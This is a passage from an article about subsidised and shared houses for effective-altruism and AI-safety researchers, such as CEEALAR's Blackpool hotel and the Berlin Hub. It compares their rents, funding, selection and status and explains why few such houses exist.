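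Only about half the housemates were effective altruists, and they seldom talked about the movement's causes. But one housemate, who worked at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, persuaded Baik to take AI safety seriously when they talked in the kitchen. Another introduced Baik to a start-up programme and Baik volunteered there. One house also put up more than ten travellers. These benefits, which cost donors nothing, are among those CEEALAR claims for living together.

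The drawback is the rent. Sam Anschell, who commented on Baik's post, lived in a San Francisco building where a four-bedroom flat cost $6,500 a month in 2022. After its tenants moved out, the landlord let it for $9,000, or $2,250 a room. That is nearly twice what the hotel spent on each grantee in 2023/24, and it does not include food. Anschell's own rent had risen by only about 2% in four years because California limits increases for existing tenants. He calculated that a group that kept its lease and replaced its members one at a time would save each person $7,110 a year.

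A shared house needs someone to find the next tenant. Spencer Ericson advised founders to agree in writing on who pays the landlord, who finds a replacement when someone leaves, and whether this duty continues after the original lease ends. Otherwise the person who stays longest can end up responsible for the whole house. Like a charity, a shared house can depend on one tired organiser. If the house closes, four or five people have to move, but no donor loses money.

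| House | Location | Subsidy | Selection | Required work | Owner | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR's hotel | Blackpool | full or partial for grantees | staff | project on existential risk, for grantees | the charity | very probably open |
| Pause House | Blackpool | full for those without income | by application | 20 hours a week towards a pause | apparently Colbourn | opened; now unclear |
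| Berlin Hub | Berlin | planned for some residents | advisers and residents | not settled | would have rented | never opened |
| Aurea | Berlin | none | trial month, then consensus | none | unknown | unclear |
| Cavendish Labs | Vermont | food, housing and stipend for fellows | by application | technical research | unknown | unclear |
| Baik's two houses | New York and San Francisco | none | interviews | none | landlords | one or both probably open |

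### Why there are so few

Houses that offer free lodging need cheap buildings, which are usually far from the people researchers want to meet. The Vermont institute planned regular trips to Boston to make up for this. The Berlin founders instead chose a city with an active community, but could not offer everyone free lodging there.

A house like this also needs a donor who can commit a large sum before there are any results. Colbourn had used some of his cryptocurrency gains to buy a building, so his residents would not lose it if the market later fell, but the Berlin donor's money was still in cryptocurrency when prices crashed. A founder without such a donor has to persuade a foundation to pay for an empty building, and foundations find it easier to judge a named researcher or a course with a start and end date. Cavendish Labs could describe its offer as a fellowship, as AFFINE later did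 with its plan.

Finding people to do the work is also difficult. Many people offered to help with the Berlin Hub, but Seehrich struggled to delegate because the tasks changed quickly and most volunteers lived elsewhere. Someone who can handle leases, budgets, cooking rotas and quarrels can usually find better-paid work. Five tenants sharing a house can divide these jobs among themselves.

Demand for a second free house is uncertain too. The Berlin founders counted at least 42 people in Europe who wanted to do alignment research, but did not show how many would move into a shared building. The Blackpool hotel had empty rooms in 2023/24, so a donor could have housed more researchers there for about £200 a month each.
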